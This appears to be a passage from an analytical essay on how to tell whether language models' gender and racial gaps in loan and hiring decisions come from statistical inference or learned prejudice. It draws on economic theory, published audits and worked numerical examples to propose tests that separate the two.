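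The procedure for choosing words can also introduce a gender skew. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in words in a flexible order and can add several at once. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tested such models on prompts for which their probabilities didn't favour either sex. With a common selection rule, the model LLaDA made the main character male 55% of the time when it filled in one token per step and 80% when it filled in four. A different rule, which settled the character's sex before the rest of the text, kept the share at 51% to 52% even with four tokens per step. The additional male skew came from how the software selected words, so a better estimate of the facts would not have removed it.

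### Associations and decisions

Zhong and colleagues tested their argument with the Word Embedding Association Test. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, or vectors, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For each word, the test calculates

association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

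It then compares two sets of words, such as "engineer" and "pilot" with "nurse" and "teacher". The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. It is positive when the associations match the stereotype and negative when they reverse it. Zhong and colleagues tested seven models in English and Chinese, using 14 pairs of word sets that covered occupations, personality traits and financial activities.

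The English results for BERT-base, a small model from 2018, followed traditional stereotypes closely. The much larger Llama 3.1 base models showed less bias, and in some tests their associations were reversed. LLaMAFin, a model adapted to financial text, had stronger biases than the Llama 3.1 models. Zhong and colleagues partly attribute this to stereotypes in financial writing, which would support their premise about the training text. But LLaMAFin has 7 billion parameters and the two Llama 3.1 models have 8 and 70 billion, so it isn't simply one of them with financial text added.

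None of these models judged an applicant in the test. An association between "engineer" and men may reflect the fact that most engineers are men, which does not show whether male engineers are better. A model with this association could still give equally qualified men and women the same score, and a model without it could mark women down for some other reason. To support the claim about decisions, the researchers would need to show that models with stronger associations also have larger gaps in scores between groups when applicants' files are otherwise identical.

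The gender patterns a model gives when questioned may also differ from those that appear when it performs a task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduced country-specific patterns when asked about them, but favoured men when they generated media in local languages.

The reversed results in the Llama models don't fit easily with the argument that minimising loss on biased text leads to a bias towards men. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Meta, Llama's developer, may have overcorrected the bias when it balanced the subjects in its training text, removed duplicates and filtered out personal information. They didn't test this explanation by training models on differently prepared text. Meta also balanced subjects such as entertainment and science, not men and women, so it isn't clear why this would reverse a gender stereotype.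 But if they are right, the direction of the association depends on which text a developer keeps, and minimising loss would be just as rational on text that favours women.

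## What learned prejudice would be in a language model

Zhong and colleagues are right that dislike of women plays no part in training, but the finished model's answers could still contain something like what Becker called a taste for discrimination. Whether they do depends on what prejudice means in a system that may have no feelings.

A system can treat groups differently without feelings or rules about them. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson describes a simple program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It stores the ages of people already labelled good or bad, and gives each new person the most common label among the few people closest in age. If most of the older people are labelled "bad", other older people will get that label too, although nobody wrote a stereotype into the code. Johnson argues that human implicit bias can arise in the same way. Prejudice in a language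 model therefore has to be defined by the answers the model gives.

### A penalty that never changes

On one definition, a model is prejudiced if it marks down every application from a group by the same amount, regardless of what else is in the file. Better information about an applicant should reduce the effect of a guess based on the group, but not the effect of a dislike of the group, as in the comparison of the misinformed and prejudiced lenders.

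Human prejudice often varies more from case to case. In *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, white participants assessed Black and white job candidates in 1988–89, and a different set of white participants did so ten years later. Both sets treated Black and white candidates alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or weak, but discriminated against Black candidates when the qualifications were ambiguous. Under this definition, the participants would not count as prejudiced, because the penalty they applied depended on the candidate's qualifications.

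Whether a penalty is constant also depends on the scale. Suppose a model subtracts 0.4 from the log odds of approval for every woman. If a man has a 50% chance of approval, a woman with the same file has a 40% chance. If he has a 95% chance, she has a 93% chance. The penalty is constant in log odds but shrinks from ten percentage points to two in approval rates, and the idea of prejudice doesn't determine which scale to use.

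Poor inference can also produce a constant effect. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models which patient in each simulated pair should have priority. Some patient fields tended to have higher values in one of two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how well those fields predicted the patient's risk. The models also saw 80 other patients with their risk scores.

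Giving a patient the other group's values in the group-linked fields changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's probability of choosing that patient by 24 percentage points when the fields were uninformative. The change was 21 points when the fields were informative enough to justify 23, according to a regression on the same 80 patients. For three of the four models combined, reliance on the fields rose by only about 0.05 points for every point that the evidence justified. In a repeated test of the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose by 0.28 points.

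Dislike of a group can't explain the effect, because the models never saw anyone's group and the effect appeared even when the fields had neutral medical names. Part of the cause was the format of the fields. Three of the four models relied on them clearly less when the same information appeared as arbitrary codes than when it appeared as levels 1 to 4. The models seem to have treated the levels as a scale of need whether or not the examples supported this.

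### A sacrifice of accuracy or profit

A language model has no profit to give up, so Becker's measure would have to use lost accuracy instead. A model would be prejudiced if its group penalty made its predictions less accurate. But this definition would also label a misinformed lender prejudiced, even though that lender loses money through an honest mistake.

It can also miss real prejudice, because prejudice is sometimes profitable. A manager who dislikes nobody may increase profits by turning away people whom prejudiced customers want to avoid. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds something similar in a theoretical model of a firm that has no taste for discrimination but trains an algorithm on a prejudiced person's decisions. Firms earn more on average over time with an algorithm that passes the bias on if discrimination is widespread enough, and with one that reverses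 the bias if there is little discrimination.

We would also have to decide what the model should predict accurately, because a penalty that makes it worse at predicting repayment may make it better at predicting what a loan officer will write.

### A group effect beyond the estimate

The most useful definition compares the model's answer with its own estimate of the applicant's merit. A model has a learned prejudice if changing the group changes its answer by more or less than the change in that estimate can explain:

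learned prejudice = group gap − the part of the gap that the estimates explain

In the loan example, the model approved the man 78% of the time and the woman 71%. Suppose it estimates his chance of repaying at 91% and hers at 89%, and that a two-point difference in estimated repayment between two men changes their approval rates by four points. Inference then explains four of the seven points, and the other three are learned prejudice. If the model gave both applicants a 90% chance of repaying, all seven points would be learned prejudice.

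This definition follows economists' distinction between inference and taste. The misinformed lender isn't prejudiced under it, because his mistake is in his estimate. The penalty may vary from file to file, and the definition doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. Researchers have to define merit in advance, for example as repayment within three years, because otherwise they could describe almost any preference as a judgement of merit.

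The hardest case is a prejudice that lowers the estimate itself. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less educated than writers of standard American English. Sixteen rated them as less intelligent, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The dialect has its own consistent grammar, so using it is poor evidence of low intelligence. If a model rejects such a writer because it estimates low ability, the gap disappears when the estimate is held fixed, so the rejection doesn't count as prejudice under the definition.

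That result is uncomfortable because the model may have learned the low estimate from contemptuous writing. If the estimate is wrong, the model's use of it is inaccurate statistical discrimination, which can harm the applicant just as much. Outcome data could expose the error, but no one can tell from the estimate or the decision alone whether the error began with somebody's dislike.

It can also be unclear which estimate is the model's own. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal activity associated with expertise. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the models chose to hire candidates from a set of 111 résumés for an IT job. Internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even when the models' decisions didn't directly show a difference. If a model stated equal estimates for a man and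 a woman but had a weaker internal signal for the woman, a gap in its decisions might count as prejudice when judged against the stated estimates but as inference when judged against the internal signal.

A model's beliefs and choices can also change separately as it reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a case in which reasoning made a model less certain about a location, judging by its internal activity, but led it to a much better action. The estimate a model gives in response to one prompt may therefore differ from the one it uses to make a decision in another. Researchers should ask for the estimate under conditions as close as possible to those of the decision, and check it against internal signals.

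### The clerk and the loan officer

Suppose a loan officer reads each applicant's file and then interviews the applicant. In both group A and group B, half of the applicants with a particular file make a strong impression, and 95% of them would repay. The other half make a weak impression, and 85% of them would repay. The officer lends to members of group A if he thinks they are at least 80% likely to repay, but he dislikes group B and requires 90% from its members. He therefore approves everyone from A with this file and refuses the half from B who make a weak impression.

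A clerk sits in on the interviews, and the bank pays him for each of the officer's decisions he predicts correctly. He has nothing against group B, but he soon notices that the officer refuses its members whenever they make a weak impression, and he predicts these refusals correctly every time.

The bank then dismisses the officer and uses the clerk's predictions as its decisions. It still refuses a loan to a member of group B with an 85% chance of repaying, and grants one to a member of group A with the same chance. If the bank asked the clerk about repayment, he would say 85% for both. His verdicts contain a learned prejudice because they differ for people he thinks equally likely to repay. The prejudice is copied, because he learned it by predicting the decisions of a prejudiced officer.

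A loss-minimising model trained on the officer's decisions would copy it too. Its loss is lowest when the probability it assigns to a yes equals the share of such applicants that the officer approves. That share depends on the extra ten points he demands from group B, even though the training procedure doesn't specify them. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves more generally that an algorithm that learns to imitate someone's decisions makes less favourable predictions for a group the more prejudiced that person is against it.

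The clerk draws an accurate inference about the officer rather than the applicant. A model's output can therefore reflect a taste for discrimination even if the training procedure has none.

The clerk's work can be prejudiced even though he dislikes nobody, and saying so need not be unfair to him. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the question of who is responsible for a bias from the question of where in the system it is. We can learn little about whether a model is biased from its programmers' pure intentions. Likewise, the clerk may be blameless while his predictions expose the applicant to the officer's prejudice.

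St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to help choose applicants for interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, a member of staff wrote the program after studying how the school made these choices, and adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of 90% to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The program inferred race from surnames and places of birth, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

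*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the case as an example of discriminatory training data. But we can't tell from the program's scores why the panel had marked these applicants down, because a program that imitates a panel will reproduce the panel's dislikes and false beliefs equally well. The editorial mentions worries about women's family commitments and overseas doctors' English, though it notes that all the applicants concerned would have had good English.

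### A model trained on repayment

Now suppose the bank trains a second model to predict repayment. To get complete records, the bank lends to every applicant for a while. It trains the model on the files but not the interviews. In both groups, 90% of applicants with this file repay, so the model gives both the same estimate. If group B repaid less often, the model would give its members a lower estimate, which would be accurate statistical discrimination. The officer's dislike could affect the estimates only by affecting repayment itself, for instance if he had imposed harsher terms on group B.

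The result depends on having the complete records. The table shows what models trained on different versions of the bank's data would predict for applicants with this file.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's approval | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 90% | 47.5% |
| Repayment, among approved borrowers only | 90% | 95% |
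| Repayment, after lending to everyone | 90% | 90% |

A model trained only on approved borrowers favours the group the loan officer was prejudiced against, because he approved only those members who impressed him. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It requires a prejudiced decision-maker, missing outcomes for the people he rejected, and something he saw that the records leave out. If the training data count refused applicants as defaulters, the model learns his prejudice instead.

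Rambachan and Roth checked this with records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013, which they altered to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while one that predicted whether the police would search someone placed more of them there. The "taste" in their mathematics can also represent a misperception, so a false belief would have the same effects.

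A language model's training text contains reports of both loan decisions and repayment, and the prompt may affect which of them influence its answer more. "Should the bank approve this loan?" resembles the question the clerk answered, while "Will this borrower repay?" resembles the second model's task.

### A preference for a disadvantaged group

A taste can also favour a group. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* uses the word "nepotism" for giving up income to stay close to members of a group. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a 1982 model by Goldberg in which firms gain satisfaction from employing one group, instead of suffering from employing the other. In Becker's formula, a preference for group B is a negative d. If A workers earn $25 an hour and B workers $26, an employer with d = −2 treats the B worker's wage as $24 and hires her, paying an extra $1 an hour.

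Post-training could instil such a preference in a model if raters object more when it rejects women than when it rejects equally good men. This could be an unintended side effect of teaching the model not to disparage women. Wang, Shen and Thaler measured larger advantages for women and Black candidates after post-training. Their finding is consistent with an instilled preference, but it could also come from changes in the model's estimates of candidates.

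The case for calling this prejudice is that a definition should treat bonuses and penalties alike. A man who loses a job because the model adds a bonus to an equally good woman's score is in the same position as a woman who loses one because the model penalises hers. When candidates compete for a fixed number of jobs, adding a point to every woman's score produces the same ranking as taking a point off every man's. A definition that counted only bonuses or only penalties would depend on which group we sympathised with.

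It seems best to apply the term "learned prejudice" to effects both for and against a group, and to argue separately about whether a particular effect is justified. The term fits some effects poorly, because "prejudice" usually suggests hostility or an unexamined judgement, and a preference that developers adopt openly to offset past unfairness is neither. Such a preference may even correct a mistake. If a model underestimates women's repayment by two points, a bonus of the same size makes its decisions more accurate.

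### JobFair's test

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort models' gender gaps into the economists' two categories. They called a gap "statistical" if it changed with the amount of information in a CV, and "taste-based" if it did not.

The researchers took 300 real CVs, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed names and other signs of gender. They then made three versions of each CV, marked "Gender: Male", marked "Gender: Female" or left unmarked. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each CV, with 1 as the best. To vary how much information the models had, they repeated the test with random selections of about 10%, 40% and 60% of each CV's contents.

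On full CVs, seven of the ten models ranked women significantly higher than men in at least one of the three industries, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three. The table shows women's average lead over men on full CVs, and the study's regression estimate of how much that lead changes when a CV grows from a tenth of its length to its full length.

| Model | Women's lead, in ranks | Change with a full CV | p-value of the change | *JobFair*'s label |
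|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | +0.03 | 0.51 | Taste-based |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.22 | Taste-based |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.0012 | Taste-based |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.0036 | Taste-based |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.28 | +0.11 | 0.029 | Taste-based |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | +0.09 | 0.0002 | Both |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.0064 | Taste-based |
| Mistral Large | 0.14 | +0.01 | 0.72 | Taste-based |
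| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.32 | Taste-based |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.0001 | Both |

The labels depend heavily on the threshold for significance. Because the researchers ran about a hundred tests, they accepted a change as real only if its p-value was below 0.0005. That guards against false positives, but failing to prove a change doesn't show that a gap is constant. Six of the ten models had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead for women roughly halved as the CV included more information, much as Phelps's theory predicts, but the study still classed the gap as taste-based. The lead grew with more information in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, which the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict.

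Another problem is that the study measures taste by the constant in the regression, which is the predicted gap for a CV of one word, where the logarithm of the word count is zero. For Llama 3 8B this constant is negative, and the researchers concluded that the model had a taste-based bias against women, although it ranked women higher on full CVs in every industry. If inference matters less as information improves, any taste should be easiest to see in the most informative CVs.

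Even with better statistics, the criterion could misclassify a gap. Extra text that repeats what a CV already shows doesn't make the CV more reliable, so a gap caused by inference would stay constant and look like taste. A prejudice that appears only in unclear cases would change with the CV and look like inference. The prompt also asked whether the CV contained enough information to show that the applicant suited the role, so cutting the CV changed what the models were scoring.

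Measured against the scores for unmarked CVs, GPT-3.5's gender gap looks like a penalty for men and GPT-4o's looks mostly like a bonus for women. GPT-3.5 gave unmarked applicants an average score of 8.36, women 8.35 and men 8.05. GPT-4o gave unmarked applicants 7.75, women 8.20 and men 7.87. However, a model may also respond to the mere presence of a line about gender.

Wang and Thaler, two of the *JobFair* researchers, later reported with Shen that models' hiring behaviour was consistent with statistical discrimination, but left open whether the underlying beliefs were accurate. *JobFair* asked models to give each CV one score, but not to forecast separately how well the applicant would do the job. Its data therefore can't show whether the words "Gender: Female" raised a model's estimate of her job performance or increased her score in some other way.

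## Predictions that separate inference from prejudice

A single score for each CV can't show whether a gap comes from inference or prejudice, because either can change the score by the same amount. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary something besides the applicant's group, ask the model a further question, or find out which borrowers repay. These tests have to distinguish between accurate inference, inaccurate inference and learned prejudice.

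### Adding information

In Phelps's model, a better signal shrinks a gap that comes from inference but leaves a fixed prejudice unchanged. One test is to add relevant facts to the file and see whether the gap falls, though the result depends on whether those facts are favorable or unfavorable.

Suppose 90% of men and 80% of women with a given credit file repay, and a model's estimates match those rates. The odds of repayment are then 9 to 1 for men and 4 to 1 for women. Researchers add a fact to the file that is equally informative about both sexes. A fact three times as common among people who repay as among people who default triples the odds for both sexes, and a fact nine times as common among people who default divides the odds by nine.

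| What researchers add to the file | Man's chance of repaying | Woman's chance of repaying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaging fact | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| A favourable fact | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

All these estimates are accurate, but the gap nearly doubles after bad news and more than halves after good news.

A prejudiced model could produce the same figures. Suppose it predicts that men and women with the same file are equally likely to repay, but subtracts 0.81 from the log odds of approval for every woman. If it approves 50%, 90% and 96% of men with the three files, it will approve 31%, 80% and 92% of women. A constant penalty in log odds changes approval rates most when they are near 50%. Phelps's lender also treats the groups differently only near his cut-off. A gap concentrated among marginal applicants therefore doesn't favor either explanation.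 This also weakens the inference from the experiments in which white participants discriminated against Black candidates only when qualifications were ambiguous, because a constant penalty would have been hard to detect among candidates whom almost everyone recommended or almost everyone rejected.

A constant gap in log odds doesn't show prejudice. Converting approval rates to log odds makes the prejudiced model's gap the same for all three files, but the accurate model's gap is also constant, at 0.81. Phelps's formula predicts a shrinking gap because it concerns quality measured on a scale, whereas repayment is a yes-or-no outcome.

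A better version of the test adds the fact that the group stands in for. If women repay less often only because fewer of them have savings, sex shouldn't affect an accurate model's prediction once the file includes each applicant's savings. The gap should then disappear on any scale, whereas a gap caused by prejudice would remain. If the gap disappears, inference probably caused it. A gap that persists is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have added the wrong fact. Wang and colleagues did the reverse by leaving work experience out of some profiles. The instruction-tuned models then penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more, which fits inference but doesn't show whether the models' beliefs were right.

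### What the file leaves out

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out a related problem with audits of human employers. When an audit gives both groups identical files and employers expect no average difference in the qualities the files omit, interview rates can still differ if those qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose employers interview applicants whose productivity is likely to exceed 60 points. The résumé accounts for some of these points, and qualities that it doesn't mention add or subtract others. The unmentioned qualities average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 in group A and 5 in group B. In the model that Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, uses to explain the critique, the chance of an interview is

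Φ[(résumé − penalty − 60) / standard deviation]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The penalty is what prejudiced employers subtract from group B.

| Résumé and employers | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé worth 50, no prejudice | 16% | 2% |
| Résumé worth 70, no prejudice | 84% | 98% |
| Résumé worth 70, penalty of 5 for group B | 84% | 84% |

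Group A has more unusually good applicants and more unusually bad ones. With a weak résumé, only an unusually good applicant reaches 60, so an audit using weak résumés would show discrimination against B. With a strong résumé, only an unusually bad applicant falls short, so an audit using strong résumés would show discrimination against A. When employers really are prejudiced, the audit with strong résumés would show no discrimination. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, warned that audits can therefore show discrimination where there is none and can miss real discrimination.

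An employer who relies on this difference in spread is still using group membership to treat applicants with equal files differently. The first two rows therefore do show a group gap, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as a measure of prejudice or of a belief about averages.

Neumark's remedy is to vary the quality of the résumés. If a qualification worth 5 points raises the number in the brackets by 0.5 for group A and by 1 for group B, the spread is twice as large in A. The researcher can then undo the division by the spread and recover the penalty. This works only if the qualification is worth the same in both groups. Researchers can check that assumption by using several qualifications, which should all give the same ratio between the groups if it holds.

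Language models suit this method because an auditor can send them thousands of résumés of varying quality. But the assumption may not hold. Wang and colleagues found that models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but gave only women and Black candidates extra credit for work experience. If a difference in spread were the only cause, disabled candidates should have received extra credit for both.

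### Asking for the model's own estimate

The most direct test follows from the definition of learned prejudice. Researchers ask the model how likely each applicant is to repay, ask separately whether to approve the loan, and fit

log odds of approval = a + b·(log odds of repayment, as the model states them) + g·(1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

If the model only makes inferences, g is zero, because the estimate already includes everything the applicant's sex contributes. Repayment records can then show whether the estimates are accurate. A negative g is a penalty for women that the estimates don't explain, and a positive g is a bonus.

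The model should estimate the probability in a separate session from its decision, or it may choose a number that justifies a decision it has already written. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability in a prompt that includes the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. It repeats the question five times for each case and averages the answers.

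Averaging matters because errors in the stated estimates can look like prejudice. In a simple linear regression,

apparent prejudice = real prejudice + (1 − reliability) × the part of the gap due to inference

where reliability is the share of the variance in stated estimates, among applicants of the same sex, that reflects the estimate the model acts on. In the loan example with a gap of seven points, inference accounted for four and prejudice for three. If the stated estimates have a reliability of 0.5, the regression credits only two points to inference and reports five points of prejudice. Averaging five answers with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.83 and lowers the apparent prejudice to about 3.7 points. Errors that recur in every session don't average out.

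A model's stated estimates can also leave out information that its decisions reflect. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks and four model configurations. If a model's stated probability contained all its information about a patient's condition, adding its decision would not improve a prediction of whether the patient was ill. Adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of task and model, reducing the error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. If the omitted information differs between men and women, the regression will count that difference as prejudice.

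*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives more reason for confidence in the best models. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases in kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. The models answered some questions with a probability and others with a decision. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from these answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers.

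However, when Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in what the models had written beforehand. This is another reason to ask both questions more than once.

Researchers must also ask the model about the right outcome. A lender cares about both the chance of default and how much it can recover afterward. If a model expects the amount recovered to differ between men and women, researchers whose regression includes only the chance of repayment will mistake that expectation for prejudice. They can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the bank loses a fixed amount on every default.

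### True and reversed group statistics

Researchers can also tell the model how often men and women with a given file repay. As with the Chilean loan officers, they need to measure the model's beliefs about repayment as well as its decisions, because the gap could stay the same either if those beliefs were already accurate or if the model is prejudiced.

Stating figures that reverse the usual ranking is more informative. In the loan example, the model estimated a 91% chance of repayment for the man and 89% for the woman. Suppose the prompt says that, at this particular bank, 89% of men and 91% of women with this file repay. The four points of the gap that came from inference should now favour the woman, whether or not the original belief was accurate. Three points of prejudice would still favour the man, so the total would change from seven points in his favour to one point in hers. In general,

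prejudice = (usual gap + gap with reversed figures) / 2

which gives (7 − 1)/2 = 3 in this case. The formula assumes that the model fully accepts the figures. If it moved only halfway, to 90% for both, the second gap would be three points and the formula would report five points of prejudice. Researchers should therefore ask for the model's estimates again after giving it the figures.

The figures have to describe men and women with identical files. If they describe all men and all women, the model may reasonably treat the income and debts in the file as already accounting for part of the difference.

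A model may also ignore the figures because developers have trained it not to judge people by sex, as American credit law requires of lenders. Its failure to adjust would then reflect a rule about evidence and would not show prejudice. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may give weight to any number in the prompt simply because it is there. A useful control would present the same percentages as repayment rates for customers of two bank branches. If the model uses the figures for branches but not for sexes, it probably avoids using sex in particular.

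### The cost of a bad loan

A lender who gains G from a good loan and loses L on a bad one should approve an applicant whose chance of repaying is at least

L / (G + L)

If a lender gains $1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $9,000 when it isn't, the cut-off for approval is a 90% chance of repayment. The cut-off falls to 80% if the loss is $4,000 and rises to 95% if it is $19,000. A model that gives the man a 91% chance of repaying and the woman 89% should treat them differently only at the 90% cut-off. It should approve both at 80% and refuse both at 95%.

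One pair of applicants isn't enough to tell inference from prejudice, because prejudice would also affect decisions only near the cut-off. With many files, researchers can find the stated chance of repayment at which the model approves half of the men, and the same figure for women. If the model only makes inferences, the two figures should be equal and should change together as the costs change. If women need a higher stated chance at every level of cost, the model is applying a stricter standard to them.

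Becker's theory makes a further prediction. Suppose a lender's dislike of group B is worth d = $200 to him. He then requires its members to have a chance of repaying of at least

(L + d) / (G + L)

With the original gain and loss, the cut-off is 92% for group B and 90% for group A. If both amounts are ten times as large, group B's cut-off falls to 90.2% and group A's stays at 90%. Raising the stakes therefore removes most of a gap caused by a taste with a fixed price in dollars, but does not change a gap caused by inference. However, a learned prejudice may not have a fixed price. It could act as a constant penalty in log odds, just as large for a loan of $100,000 as for one of $10,000, so a gap that remains at higher stakes may still be caused by prejudice.

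The cost test needs a model that responds to costs as instructed. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent choices as a probability threshold, the relative costs of the two errors, or the terms of a bet. The implied cut-offs ranged from 5% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to applying them correctly. Weaker models responded less accurately and often required a higher probability to accept a choice presented as a bet. With such a model, a change in the gap might come from the wording.

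Higher costs may also change what a model treats as acceptable. *The Customer Is Always Right?* (Bunel, Tovar and Lefebvre, 2026) studies the trade-off between moral norms and economic incentives in a survey experiment on 18 models. In the experiment, an employer discriminates either to please customers or on statistical grounds, and the cost of not discriminating varies. If a model treats discrimination as acceptable when avoiding it is expensive, changing the costs in a loan prompt could change the gap without changing the model's estimates or its attitude to the group.

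### Invented groups

Researchers can replace men and women with groups that don't exist, such as the Tufa and the Reku in the hiring game. The model has no beliefs about these groups or prejudice against them from its training text. If the gap disappears, it was caused by something the model learned about men and women, which could be either a belief or a prejudice.

The test is more useful when the prompt includes repayment rates. Suppose the prompt states that 91% of Tufa and 89% of Reku with the same file repay, and the model favours the Tufa by four points. If it favours men by seven points when the prompt gives 91% for men and 89% for women, the extra three points come from what it has learned about the sexes. The researchers would still need to ask the model for its repayment estimates, in case it only partly relied on the figures for men and women. A rule against using sex could also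 distort the comparison, because the model may have no such rule about the Tufa.

Invented names may not be neutral either. One might sound like a real ethnic group, so researchers should swap the names between the two roles. They should also use a new session for each file and withhold the results of earlier decisions, so that the model can't sort the groups by chance results, as models did in the hiring game.

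### Who repays

Becker proposed another approach, called an outcome test, which compares how often approved borrowers repay. If a lender holds group B to a stricter standard, the B borrowers it approves should repay more often. The test can mislead because the average borrower may be much safer than the riskiest one the lender was willing to accept.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for loans.

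| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 10 |
| 85% | 0 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |

A fair lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, which is 80 people from each group. About 91% of the A borrowers and 85% of the B borrowers repay, so an outcome test based on averages would wrongly suggest that the lender was harder on group A. A prejudiced lender raises the cutoff to 85% for group B. He approves 80 people from A and 60 from B, of whom 91% and 87% repay. The averages still suggest discrimination against A, although he is discriminating against B. His standards can be seen only in the marginal borrowers, the riskiest people he accepts, who have an 80% chance of repaying in group A and 85% in group B.

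Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that it can mislead researchers in practice. To solve it, they estimated each group's distribution of risk together with the threshold that officers apply to that group. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), the results of this method depend on the exact form of the model that researchers assume.

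Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler rule, under which researchers conclude that a lender discriminates against a group only if he approves its members less often and those he approves repay more often. This rule would miss the prejudiced lender in the example, because his B borrowers repay less often than his A borrowers. But Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive result is correct if one group's share of the applicants with a given chance of repaying steadily rises, or steadily falls, as that chance increases. They found that this condition approximately held in data on online loans, law-school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops.

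The condition can fail when risk varies more in one group than in the other, which is also the problem in Heckman and Siegelman's critique. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same 50% threshold to everyone. The lender approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, and the approved borrowers repay at rates of 62% and 67%. Gaebler and Goel's rule would find discrimination against the second group although there is none.

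Onuchic notes that outcome tests at the margin detect bias but not statistical discrimination, whereas correspondence audits pick up both without separating them. An accurate lender passes an outcome test because he requires the same minimum chance of repayment from every group, even if he uses group membership to estimate that chance. But a lender who underestimates one group's chance of repaying will look prejudiced, as the misinformed lender did.

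A bank that uses a language model has an advantage here, because it can run the model on the same application repeatedly and identify the applications that the model approves about half the time. It could then compare how those borrowers repay. It would need to lend to all of these applicants, or to a random selection, because it can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

### An audit of online loans

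Group averages can be more informative when a lender sets an individual interest rate for each borrower. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues assume that competing lenders who are indifferent to risk will charge each borrower just enough to earn the same expected return. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, but lenders should not earn more from one group than from another. If loans to women are more profitable than loans to men, the lender has charged women too much for the risk they pose.

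The measure of profit is the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the original loan. A $1,000 loan repaid with a single payment of $1,090 a year later has a return of 9%.

Coots and colleagues applied this measure to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. A computer alone set the terms, without using race or sex. The return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Men and Black borrowers therefore received relatively favourable terms.

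In the December 2025 version of the audit, Coots and colleagues considered several explanations for the pattern. The lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so this caution should have made their loans more profitable. Differences in how well borrowers shopped around did not seem to explain the pattern either, because a simulation in which every approved applicant accepted the first offer produced similar gaps.

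The likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The lender didn't share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a conventional scoring model from the same information, without race or sex. The model slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's prices showed the same pattern. At the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers.

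Adding race and sex to the scoring model corrected these errors. It would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered Black applicants' rate by 3 points. But the model's overall ability to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones barely improved, with its AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667.

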